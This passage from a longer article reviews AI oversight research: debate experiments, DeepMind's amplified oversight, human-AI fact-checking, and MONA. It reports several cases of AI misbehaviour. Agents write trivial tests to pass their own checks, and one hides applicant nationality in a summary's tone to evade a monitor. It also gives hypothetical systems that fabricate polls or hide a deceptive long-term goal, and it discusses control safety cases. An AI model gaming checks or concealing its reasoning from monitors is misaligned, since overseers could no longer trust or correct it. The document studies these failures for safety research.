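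Letting the judge check one or two facts made the results worse. With two checks, the dishonest side won 9.4% of debates with the larger judge and 26.1% with the smaller one. The fact-checking model sometimes rejected a true statement. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of that debater's argument.

### People and models as judges in 2026

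Carro and colleagues tested both people and newer models in a study from October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. No information was hidden from the 507 human participants, but they were not experts. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research on them. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

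Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate figures match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. In another group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read a debate and before they discussed it. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes pure chance a less likely explanation. People who had just read a debate were still wrong about two times in five. They were right more often, 74% of the time, when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

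Models that received no instructions about what to believe started out far more accurate than the people:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The comparison is slightly biased against the models because most of them had probably learned the relevant facts in training and had little room to improve.

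To make the starting points more similar, the researchers instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. The researchers told the models both to keep to their assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict. The method of inducing beliefs also matters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a similar study on COVID-19 and climate change, found that models playing detailed personas judged more accurately than people.

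Carro and colleagues also tried juries, which theorists had suggested as a protection against judges who share a mistake. Expanding a panel from three models to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. When mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, discussed the debates, the accuracy of their individual verdicts rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell slightly when panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed them. In the copied panels, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct one. The mixed panels also used different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models alone.

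### A critic that may agree

The results so far don't show whether debate could provide better rewards for training. In RLAIF, a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the model for it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore asked weaker judges to mark stronger models' answers as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the whole task and the proposed answer.

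One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. In the debate condition, another copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic. It was harder to beat than the older form of consultancy because the proposer never had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a computer can check.

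The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
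|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the third fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In those three pairings, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. A critic could give the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Adding a second consultant did not eliminate the difference on the programming tasks, so the benefit there did not come simply from more computation.

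Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. The experiment cannot show how much each of the two conditions matters, because there were few pairings and the conditions were always both present or both absent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's June 2026 rewrite, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

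Their first condition also helps explain the older results, although they warn that it does not apply neatly to debates with assigned answers. When only the debaters have read the story, they always know something the judge needs. In Google DeepMind's tests where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 debaters had no such advantage when the judge was also Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemma 7B, as judge, may have been unable to use the advantage they had over it. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. The human results complicate this account, because the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and a layperson is presumably the largest. People may be better than a small model at following arguments about facts they don't know.

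Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. This matches the 2024 finding that extra rounds did not help. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters in 2026, however, an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge.

One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this set-up was a grader with added structure and did not test the adversarial debate that matters for oversight. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial, since their critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score stayed within three points of the critic's, so the judge was about as reliable as its critic. A critic that benefited from misleading the judge would be a much harder test.

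## Amplified oversight: its definition in 2025 and what changed since 2018

Researchers could score the judges in debate experiments because they knew the right answers. Nobody will have an answer key for the work where oversight matters most, so researchers need another way to say what a good verdict would be. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues gave one in their definition of amplified oversight. The goal is for a person to give feedback on a single input and output of a superhuman AI system, and for that feedback to be as good as if the person:

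1. knew and understood every reason behind the output, and
2. could reflect without any limit before reaching a verdict.

The input could be a request for a supply agreement and the output a 3,000-page draft. No lawyer meets either condition, so researchers cannot directly measure how close a method comes to this ideal. They can test the method on tasks with known answers and hope the results hold for tasks without known answers.

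### From informed oversight to a single output

The definition depends on an argument about where misaligned behaviour comes from. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to state the factor, much as people may be unable to state their unconscious biases. The factor counts as something the system "knows" if researchers could detect it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity.

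Other harms have causes outside the system. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. That information wasn't available to the chatbot, so this is a mistake and not misalignment.

Under the principle of informed oversight, an overseer could rule out misaligned behaviour by knowing everything the system knew when it produced an output and endorsing only outputs that deserve it. This assumes that misaligned behaviour always comes from reasons inside the system. The overseer needs both knowledge and good judgement, because a well-informed overseer can still be biased or careless, and a system can deceive a wise overseer who lacks the facts.

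Informed oversight requires knowledge and sound judgement about everything the system might do. Amplified oversight keeps both requirements but applies them to one input and output at a time. The knowledge comes from understanding the reasons for the output, and the sound judgement comes from unlimited reflection.

The definition Shah and colleagues gave in October 2024 lacked the second condition. It required only supervision close to that of a human who completely understood the system's reasons. One of the 2025 examples suggests why reflection matters. An AI system trades on the stock market, is rewarded for profits and is penalised for insider trading only when caught. Training might lead it to sincerely believe that its illegal trades are legitimate. An overseer who understood this belief would still have to decide whether the trades were legitimate.

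Asking the system for its reasons would not be enough. When asked about the main side effects of a plan, the system may answer honestly or decide to hide them. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would also know about a decision to hide them, but one who can only ask questions might never find out. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish amplified oversight from having an AI explain its outputs, since a convincing explanation can still be given in bad faith. In a debate, an opponent gains by exposing such an explanation.

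Even perfect informed oversight would miss dangers that the system did not foresee, such as an unexpectedly destructive property of a new chemical compound. The researchers also don't know whether such oversight will work in practice. The possibilities they consider range from current methods such as RLHF being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a superhuman system.

### Why the team avoids "scalable oversight"

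In 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that the wider research community often calls this work scalable oversight, but they preferred another name because their work does not necessarily involve scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. A company whose AI agent handles a million requests a day needs a check for each request that takes little time or compute. Amplified oversight might take hours to judge one contract, and it succeeds if that judgment is good.

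The team has not kept strictly to this distinction. The same 2024 post lists a "scalable oversight" subteam. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who worked on helping human raters at Google DeepMind, treat the two terms as synonyms. The later *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" more loosely to mean combining people and AI to supervise AI. Kenton and colleagues returned to "scalable oversight" in 2026.

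The older term, "scalable oversight", has also changed its meaning. In 2018, Leike and colleagues took it from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, who used it for the problem of training an agent with sparse human feedback. The 2025 definition leaves that problem to other research. "Informed oversight" also had a narrower meaning in 2018, when it referred to building systems that help to explain outcomes.

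### A move in Go and a loan decision

AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol is the team's standard example of an output that people cannot easily judge. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) put the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000 and note that even Go experts did not realise at first how good it was. An expert rating the move on the spot could understandably have given it a low rating, and training on such ratings would have taught AlphaGo to play more like a human.

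The ideal overseer would know why AlphaGo chose the move. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations and used neural networks to estimate who was ahead in the resulting positions. A debate could bring out the reasons that came from the search. One copy of the program would defend the move, another would give the strongest reply, and the judge could follow a single line of play until one side was clearly winning. The networks' estimates are harder to explain, because they come from patterns in a huge number of earlier games.

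Go also shows how strong the second condition is. The game is finite and both players see the whole board, so a person who could reflect without limit could work out perfect play without AlphaGo's reasons. Reflection alone would not be enough to evaluate a contract if a clause depended on facts that only the AI system had read. Go is also an easy case because the result of the game eventually shows who was right.

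A loan decision is harder to oversee. Shah and colleagues give decision systems that unfairly reject applicants from minority groups as one example of misalignment. A model might reject an application because of a pattern across a hundred details, one that it learned from millions of past loans and that no one has named. The pattern might be a good sign that the applicant won't repay, or it might mostly track ethnicity. In either case, the model could cite a short employment history when asked why.

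The right feedback under this definition differs between the two cases, because a person who understood the pattern would endorse one decision and reject the other. But most methods of amplified oversight work through explanations and arguments. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem and require methods to take such reasons into account even if nobody can make them explicit, but they do not explain how debate would do so. An opponent in a debate could perhaps show that the recommendation changes when only the applicant's name does. This would reveal something about the reason without describing it, but only if the opponent thought to test the name.

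Interpretability research might eventually let overseers look inside the model for its reasons, but in 2025 the researchers considered the field too young for this.

### Where oversight fits in the 2025 approach

Shah and colleagues divide the training of an aligned model into three parts. The first, amplified oversight, produces a signal that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. In the second, developers use this signal to change the model's behaviour. The third, robust training, determines which situations the model has to encounter under oversight so that it also behaves well in others.

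The signal is hard to use because good oversight is expensive and the budget is limited. Lawyers might spend a week comparing two drafts, but their choice gives the training process at most about one bit of information. The researchers suggest collecting written criticism, or feedback on each step of the work, to learn more from the same effort. Developers can also train cheaper AI judges to approximate the expensive verdicts. These judges may pass difficult cases on for further guidance, but amplified oversight has to produce a verdict.

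Robust training deals with goal misgeneralisation, which better feedback does not prevent. An extreme example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a very large number, like the 617-digit number in the obfuscated argument example. Overseers could correctly approve every output during training and still miss the problem, because nobody can write the input that triggers it. As a possible remedy, Shah and colleagues mention altering the network's internal activity so that the model behaves as if its input contained the factors, then training it not to misbehave. Developers would have to avoid creating an internal state that represents the bad action as what they want, because the training would then target the wrong thing.

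Amplified oversight addresses reward hacking and leaves goal misgeneralisation to other methods. Shah and colleagues had already written in 2024 that even perfect amplified oversight would not clearly be enough for alignment.

In the 2025 approach, Shah and colleagues also discuss deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. They say this requires three factors: reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and greater capability. If all three are required, perfect oversight would prevent deceptive alignment by removing reward hacking. But faulty feedback may not be strictly necessary for deception. The agent that followed the wrong guide through the coloured spheres learned its goal from correct feedback, and a more capable system might do the same and then hide that goal. Faulty feedback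 probably still makes deception more likely, because it rewards systems for hiding their mistakes.

The approach also has a second line of defence, which uses monitoring and computer security to limit harm if a model is misaligned despite its training.

### Why debate and not weak-to-strong generalisation

Amplified oversight is meant to improve the feedback, while weak-to-strong generalisation, which OpenAI researchers studied in 2023, is meant to work even when the feedback is flawed. Developers change the model's architecture, training objective or another part of the training setup so that a strong model learns what its weak supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors. For example, a model trained on a junior lawyer's marks on simple contracts might judge complicated ones better than the junior lawyer could.

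Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is that there is no good theory of how training choices affect generalisation. Without one, developers cannot guarantee that the model will generalise as they want. It might learn to identify what the junior lawyer was trying to identify, or it might learn to predict the junior lawyer's marks, including the mistakes. The two could look the same on simple contracts.

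Related attempts to find out what a model knows had given the team some reason for caution. One method searched a network's internal activity for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Sebastian Farquhar and others showed that arbitrary features could satisfy this test equally well. In practice, the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the data.

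The team gave two reasons for concentrating on debate. Debate's theoretical properties let researchers study some aspects of oversight before superhuman systems exist, and language models can already argue, so researchers can also run experiments. Shah and colleagues said they were currently more hopeful about improving oversight through debate than about controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it, mainly because they believed in debate's theoretical properties.

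The case for preferring debate is reasonable but not decisive. A theorem about ideal debaters does not show that trained models will behave like them, and experiments up to 2025 had given mixed results. Debate also doesn't avoid the problem of generalisation, because debates can cover only a small share of a model's outputs, and robust training has to ensure that the model behaves well on the rest. With debate, though, developers would at least start with feedback they had reason to trust.

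### The 2018 and 2025 versions compared

| | 2018 proposal | 2025 approach |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All specification problems, for one agent and one user | Good feedback on single outputs, as one part of a layered defence |
| Central assumption | Evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it | Refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one |
| Main method | Recursive reward modeling | Debate |
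| Unit of supervision | The outcome of an agent's behaviour | One input and output, including the reasons behind it |
| Evidence of safety | Safety certificates | Safety cases |

The largest change is in scope. Leike and colleagues described reward modeling as a "one-stop solution" for specification problems, in which an agent's incentives differ from what its user wants. They knew that an agent with the right reward could still behave badly in new situations, and suggested adversarial training to prevent this, but they treated the problem as an obstacle within a single plan. By 2025 that problem had become a separate area of research, and the approach included further protection in case both areas failed.

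The goal had also narrowed to the near future. In 2018 the researchers wanted a solution that would keep working for superhuman agents, and they dismissed anything less as a stopgap. In 2025 Shah and colleagues assumed that AI capabilities would grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research put into them, so developers could prepare for the next few steps and leave more powerful systems for later. They also thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers could quickly add to existing training.

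Neither central assumption implies the other. A lawyer may find it much easier to judge a contract clause than to write one, as the 2018 assumption requires, and still be unable to follow a debate in which the dishonest debater hides the flaw in an obfuscated argument. A debate might also settle whether a 3,000-page draft is sound even though no lawyer could evaluate the whole draft, because the opponent only has to find a flaw that the lawyer can recognise. The newer assumption requires less of the judge but more of the debaters. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that whether it holds was still a major focus of research.

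In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling and discussed debate in a list of alternatives. In the 2025 approach, debate is the main example of amplified oversight, and recursive reward modeling gets a few sentences under other forms of AI assistance.

In 2018, users judged outcomes and could also give feedback on the agent's reasoning. The 2025 definition includes the system's reasons in what people supervise. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that designs a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, so it fabricates polls in its favour and hides the complaints. An evaluator who saw only the plan and the polls might approve a design they would reject if they knew the system's reasons.

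Judging outcomes has an advantage, however, because no one has to understand the system's reasoning. An imperfect version of the 2018 method is easy to picture, since a user can look at results with an assistant's help. It is less clear what understanding most of a system's reasons would mean, or whether the missing reasons would be the important ones.

The two papers also differ on how developers would show that a system is safe. Leike and colleagues hoped for safety certificates that would convince an outsider. They noted that researchers had formally verified properties of networks with over a million parameters, and thought this might soon be possible for reinforcement learning models of practical size. Seven years later, Shah and colleagues wrote that such verification was feasible only for small neural networks.

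They turned to safety cases and considered two kinds the most concrete at the time. An inability case is an argument that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A control case is an argument that safeguards would prevent harm even if the system were misaligned. In a December 2025 interview, Shah told Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that in the medium term his team would probably rely on control arguments to show that Gemini is safe from misalignment when the company uses it internally.

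Neither kind of case assumes that the model is aligned, so progress in training aligned models would do little to strengthen either directly. Amplified oversight could still help a control case by helping people judge suspicious outputs better. A third kind of case, that training gave the model no incentive to pursue unwanted goals, would require good oversight. Shah and colleagues considered this kind speculative and possibly incomplete on its own. The problem extends beyond Google DeepMind. Irving told Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

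Much of the original idea survived these changes. In both versions, AI systems help people make judgements that would otherwise be too difficult, and the resulting feedback trains another system. Both break a hard evaluation into smaller questions that a person can answer, and both depend on people answering them well. In 2025 the researchers were more explicit that people may be systematically biased even on simple questions. They also left open how much of the judging people should eventually delegate to AI. Tom Everitt and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

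The 2018 and 2025 papers both mention AlphaGo's 37th move, but they use it to illustrate different problems. In 2018 it was an example of the creative solutions that developers want to keep while they eliminate cheating, and in 2025 it was an example of an output that people cannot judge. Both problems arise when an overseer can't tell whether a surprising move is brilliant or a trick.

### The turn towards production models in 2026

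In the December 2025 interview, Shah told Wiblin that his team's main difficulty had shifted from deciding what to do to putting it into practice at a large company. Google has to produce a single set of model weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to speaking many languages and running fast. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect any of the other requirements, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would build the obvious solution, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

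Shah and Farquhar described the same shift in July 2026, writing that the team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting its work into production. They gave three reasons for working on the alignment of current models, which the team had previously avoided. Solutions for current models may carry over to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research, if the two are similar enough. Choices made now may also influence later models. And if progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini might do AI research themselves and would need to be aligned.

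These reasons bring the team closer to the goal Leike adopted at OpenAI of supervising AI systems that do alignment research. In 2025, Shah and colleagues had distinguished their approach from OpenAI's, saying they saw automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as its primary aim.

Amplified oversight was the first of the team's three "big bets" in 2024. The 2026 summary highlighted the team's work on models' written reasoning, Google's framework for severe risks, and technical planning, which included the 2025 approach. It listed amplified oversight further down, as one of several research areas. Shah and Farquhar described the aim of amplified oversight more simply than before, as enabling weak overseers to give strong AI systems good incentives during training.

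This does not show that the team had lost interest. Its debate experiments were still unpublished, and the summary does not include the number of people working in each area. A method for supervising superhuman systems would also naturally produce fewer results for current products than monitoring does.

Work on written reasoning is also relevant to the 2025 definition, because it offers another way to learn an AI system's reasons. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. On easy tasks, this text often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that on hard tasks the model needs the text to succeed, so the relevant information must be in it. If so, an overseer could read some of the system's reasons without a debate.

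They add that this argument does not show that people can understand the text, though current models tend to reason in ordinary language. The opportunity may also be temporary. According to Wiblin, Shah's median estimate was that this kind of monitoring would remain useful for about four to five years. If later models reason in a form that people can't read, overseers will again need other ways to learn why a system produced an output.

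## Helping human raters and limiting how far the AI plans

Most of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight is on debate, but Shah and Farquhar also describe two other lines of research. One combines the judgements of people and AI so that the result is more accurate than either alone. The other, called MONA, changes the AI's training objective instead of strengthening the overseer, so that the AI has less reason to make plans the overseer can't follow.

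### When two imperfect judges beat one

Human-AI complementarity is the condition in which people and AI together judge more accurately than either alone. It requires that they make different mistakes, and that someone can tell whose answer to use. Suppose an AI system and a lawyer each sort the same 100 contract clauses into sound and faulty ones:

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
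| AI right | 70 | 15 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 5 |

The AI gets 85 clauses right and the lawyer gets 80. They have only five mistakes in common, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 95 right. If the lawyer had also missed every clause that the AI missed, that person would get only 85 right, and the lawyer would add nothing.

The AI's confidence can partly replace a perfect chooser, which nobody has. Suppose the AI is unsure about 20 of the clauses and gets 10 of them right, while the lawyer gets 14 right. On the other 80, the AI gets 75 right. Using the lawyer's answers for the 20 doubtful clauses and the AI's for the rest gives 89 correct answers, four more than the AI alone. The remaining gap to 95 comes partly from clauses on which the AI is confident but wrong, because the lawyer's answers to those aren't used.

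### Checking facts with AI help

Google DeepMind's researchers tried this on fact-checking. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers explained that the task is already hard for people and that its answers are arguably more objective than judgements of quality. The AI was better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts, so experts could supply the right answers. Jain and colleagues credit Geoffrey Irving and Jonathan Uesato with leading the rater-assistance team, so Irving's influence at DeepMind extended beyond debate.

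The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict. In the first experiment, 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences without AI help.

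| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw evidence found by the AI | 91.3% |

The 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less counted as doubtful. The AI got 60.5% of them right and the raters' majority vote got 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences, though combining the AI with raters also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

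Next, they tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences. This was not obvious, because on these sentences the assistant was less accurate than the people it was assisting. Ten separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's report or none of it. These are the results for five of the groups:

| What raters saw | Individual accuracy on doubtful sentences |
|---|---|
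| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw its quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. As with GopherCite, software guaranteed that the quotations were word for word. Raters who don't see the AI's conclusion have to reach their own, and a relevant passage can help them even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

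### Why more information led to overtrust

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right. Since their overall accuracy was 69.8%, they must have been correct only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, far below the 61.5% for unaided raters on those sentences. This is overtrust, where relying on the AI leads people to make mistakes they would not have made by themselves. Overall, the extra information helped about as much as it hurt.

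Showing raters the AI's overall verdict with a confidence score significantly reduced their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, while showing the verdict alone did not. This happened even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and were low on these sentences, and the interface warned that the information could be misleading. Overtrust persisted in another test, in which the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accurate work. People probably overtrust the AI because agreeing with a finished argument is easier than checking it, and a number makes the argument look more precise.

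The opposing reports, a one-round version of debate, did not cause overtrust, but they did not help raters either. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the reports because they were twice as long as any other form of help. The AI had also never been trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence against debate.

The AI's help was less useful to raters who had more practice. When many of the same people returned for a later experiment, individual raters got 82.7% of all sentences right without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full report with confidence scores lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may also explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to the 91.3% in the first table, because that experiment was open to earlier participants. The benefit of dividing the sentences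 between people and AI is better supported, because it reappeared with the experienced raters.

### The 2026 study of safety tasks

Rishub Jain, who had moved to Sampura Research, led a broader study published in October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, lies by language models and biased answers. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

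Majority votes of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always picked the correct answer when either gave it would have reached 78.0%. People complemented either model better than the models complemented each other, because Sonnet and Gemini shared more of their errors.

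The researchers tested two kinds of help, adapted from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes:

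| Questions the AI got wrong | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, several possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The help improved people's accuracy mainly where the AI was already right, which adds nothing if the AI's answer is available anyway. On detailed unsafe plans, which an overseer most needs to catch, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list of answers and to 84.9% with the subtasks. The subtasks were also meant to divide the work between people and the AI, but on a dataset about cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

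Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not show that the help caused these changes. The assistants also could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the datasets. Still, the pattern matches the overtrust found in fact-checking, and raters again saw proposed answers as well as evidence. The study did not test the form of help that had worked best in 2025.

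Dividing the questions between people and AI also worked less well than before. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was better alone. A confidence score helps divide the questions only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

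The approach also becomes less useful as AI improves, because people do better than the AI on fewer questions. Jain and colleagues reply that people will keep an advantage on questions about what people want, where they are right by definition. This seems plausible for a user's preferences but doesn't help with a hidden flaw in a computer program.

### MONA and tricks that take several steps

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise bad behaviour at all. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare an overseer's understanding to a spotlight that scalable oversight widens. MONA instead removes the AI's incentive to step outside the spotlight.

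*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a flattering reply. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward only in combination. For example, an AI system that writes both a checklist for a contract and the contract itself could first write a checklist that is easy to satisfy.

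Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], with the sum running from j = i+1 to T

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards up to the final step T, with a factor γ of at most 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the second term:

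rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The rewards the agent actually earns later do not count towards the choice of this action.

In the contract example, suppose the overseer can check that every item on a checklist is correct but not that the list is complete. An easy checklist and a thorough one then both earn 1 point. The contract earns 1 point if the checklist was easy and 0.6 if it was thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent on the total, which is 2 points with an easy checklist and 1.6 with a thorough one, so the agent learns to write easy checklists. MONA trains the checklist step only on the checklist's own score, which is 1 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer the easy one, even if nobody catches the trick. If the overseer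 also sees that a thorough checklist will be more useful later and gives it 1.1, MONA teaches the agent to write thorough ones, again without anyone having to catch the trick.

The researchers prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they reach only the immediate situation, its reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

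### How approval makes long plans possible

An agent that optimized only for immediate reward would never gather data for a research paper if only the finished paper earned reward. Approval solves this by letting the overseer reward the data-gathering when it happens, because the paper will need the data. The agent may explain why a step is useful, and the overseer may think about it for a long time. But the overseer must base approval on how promising the step looks, not on how it turns out.

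One theorem shows that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. A second shows that if approval equals the future reward that a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. The first theorem is only an existence proof, because an overseer who could give such approval would already know how good every situation is under the best possible policy.

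### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because otherwise it was too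 good at the problems to show any improvement.

The second environment concerned loans. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it 100% of the time. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little money was left.

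The MONA agent got about 70% of the decisions right, the best possible score without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions. The other agent concealed its use of nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded references to it, so the monitor was not what drove the agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

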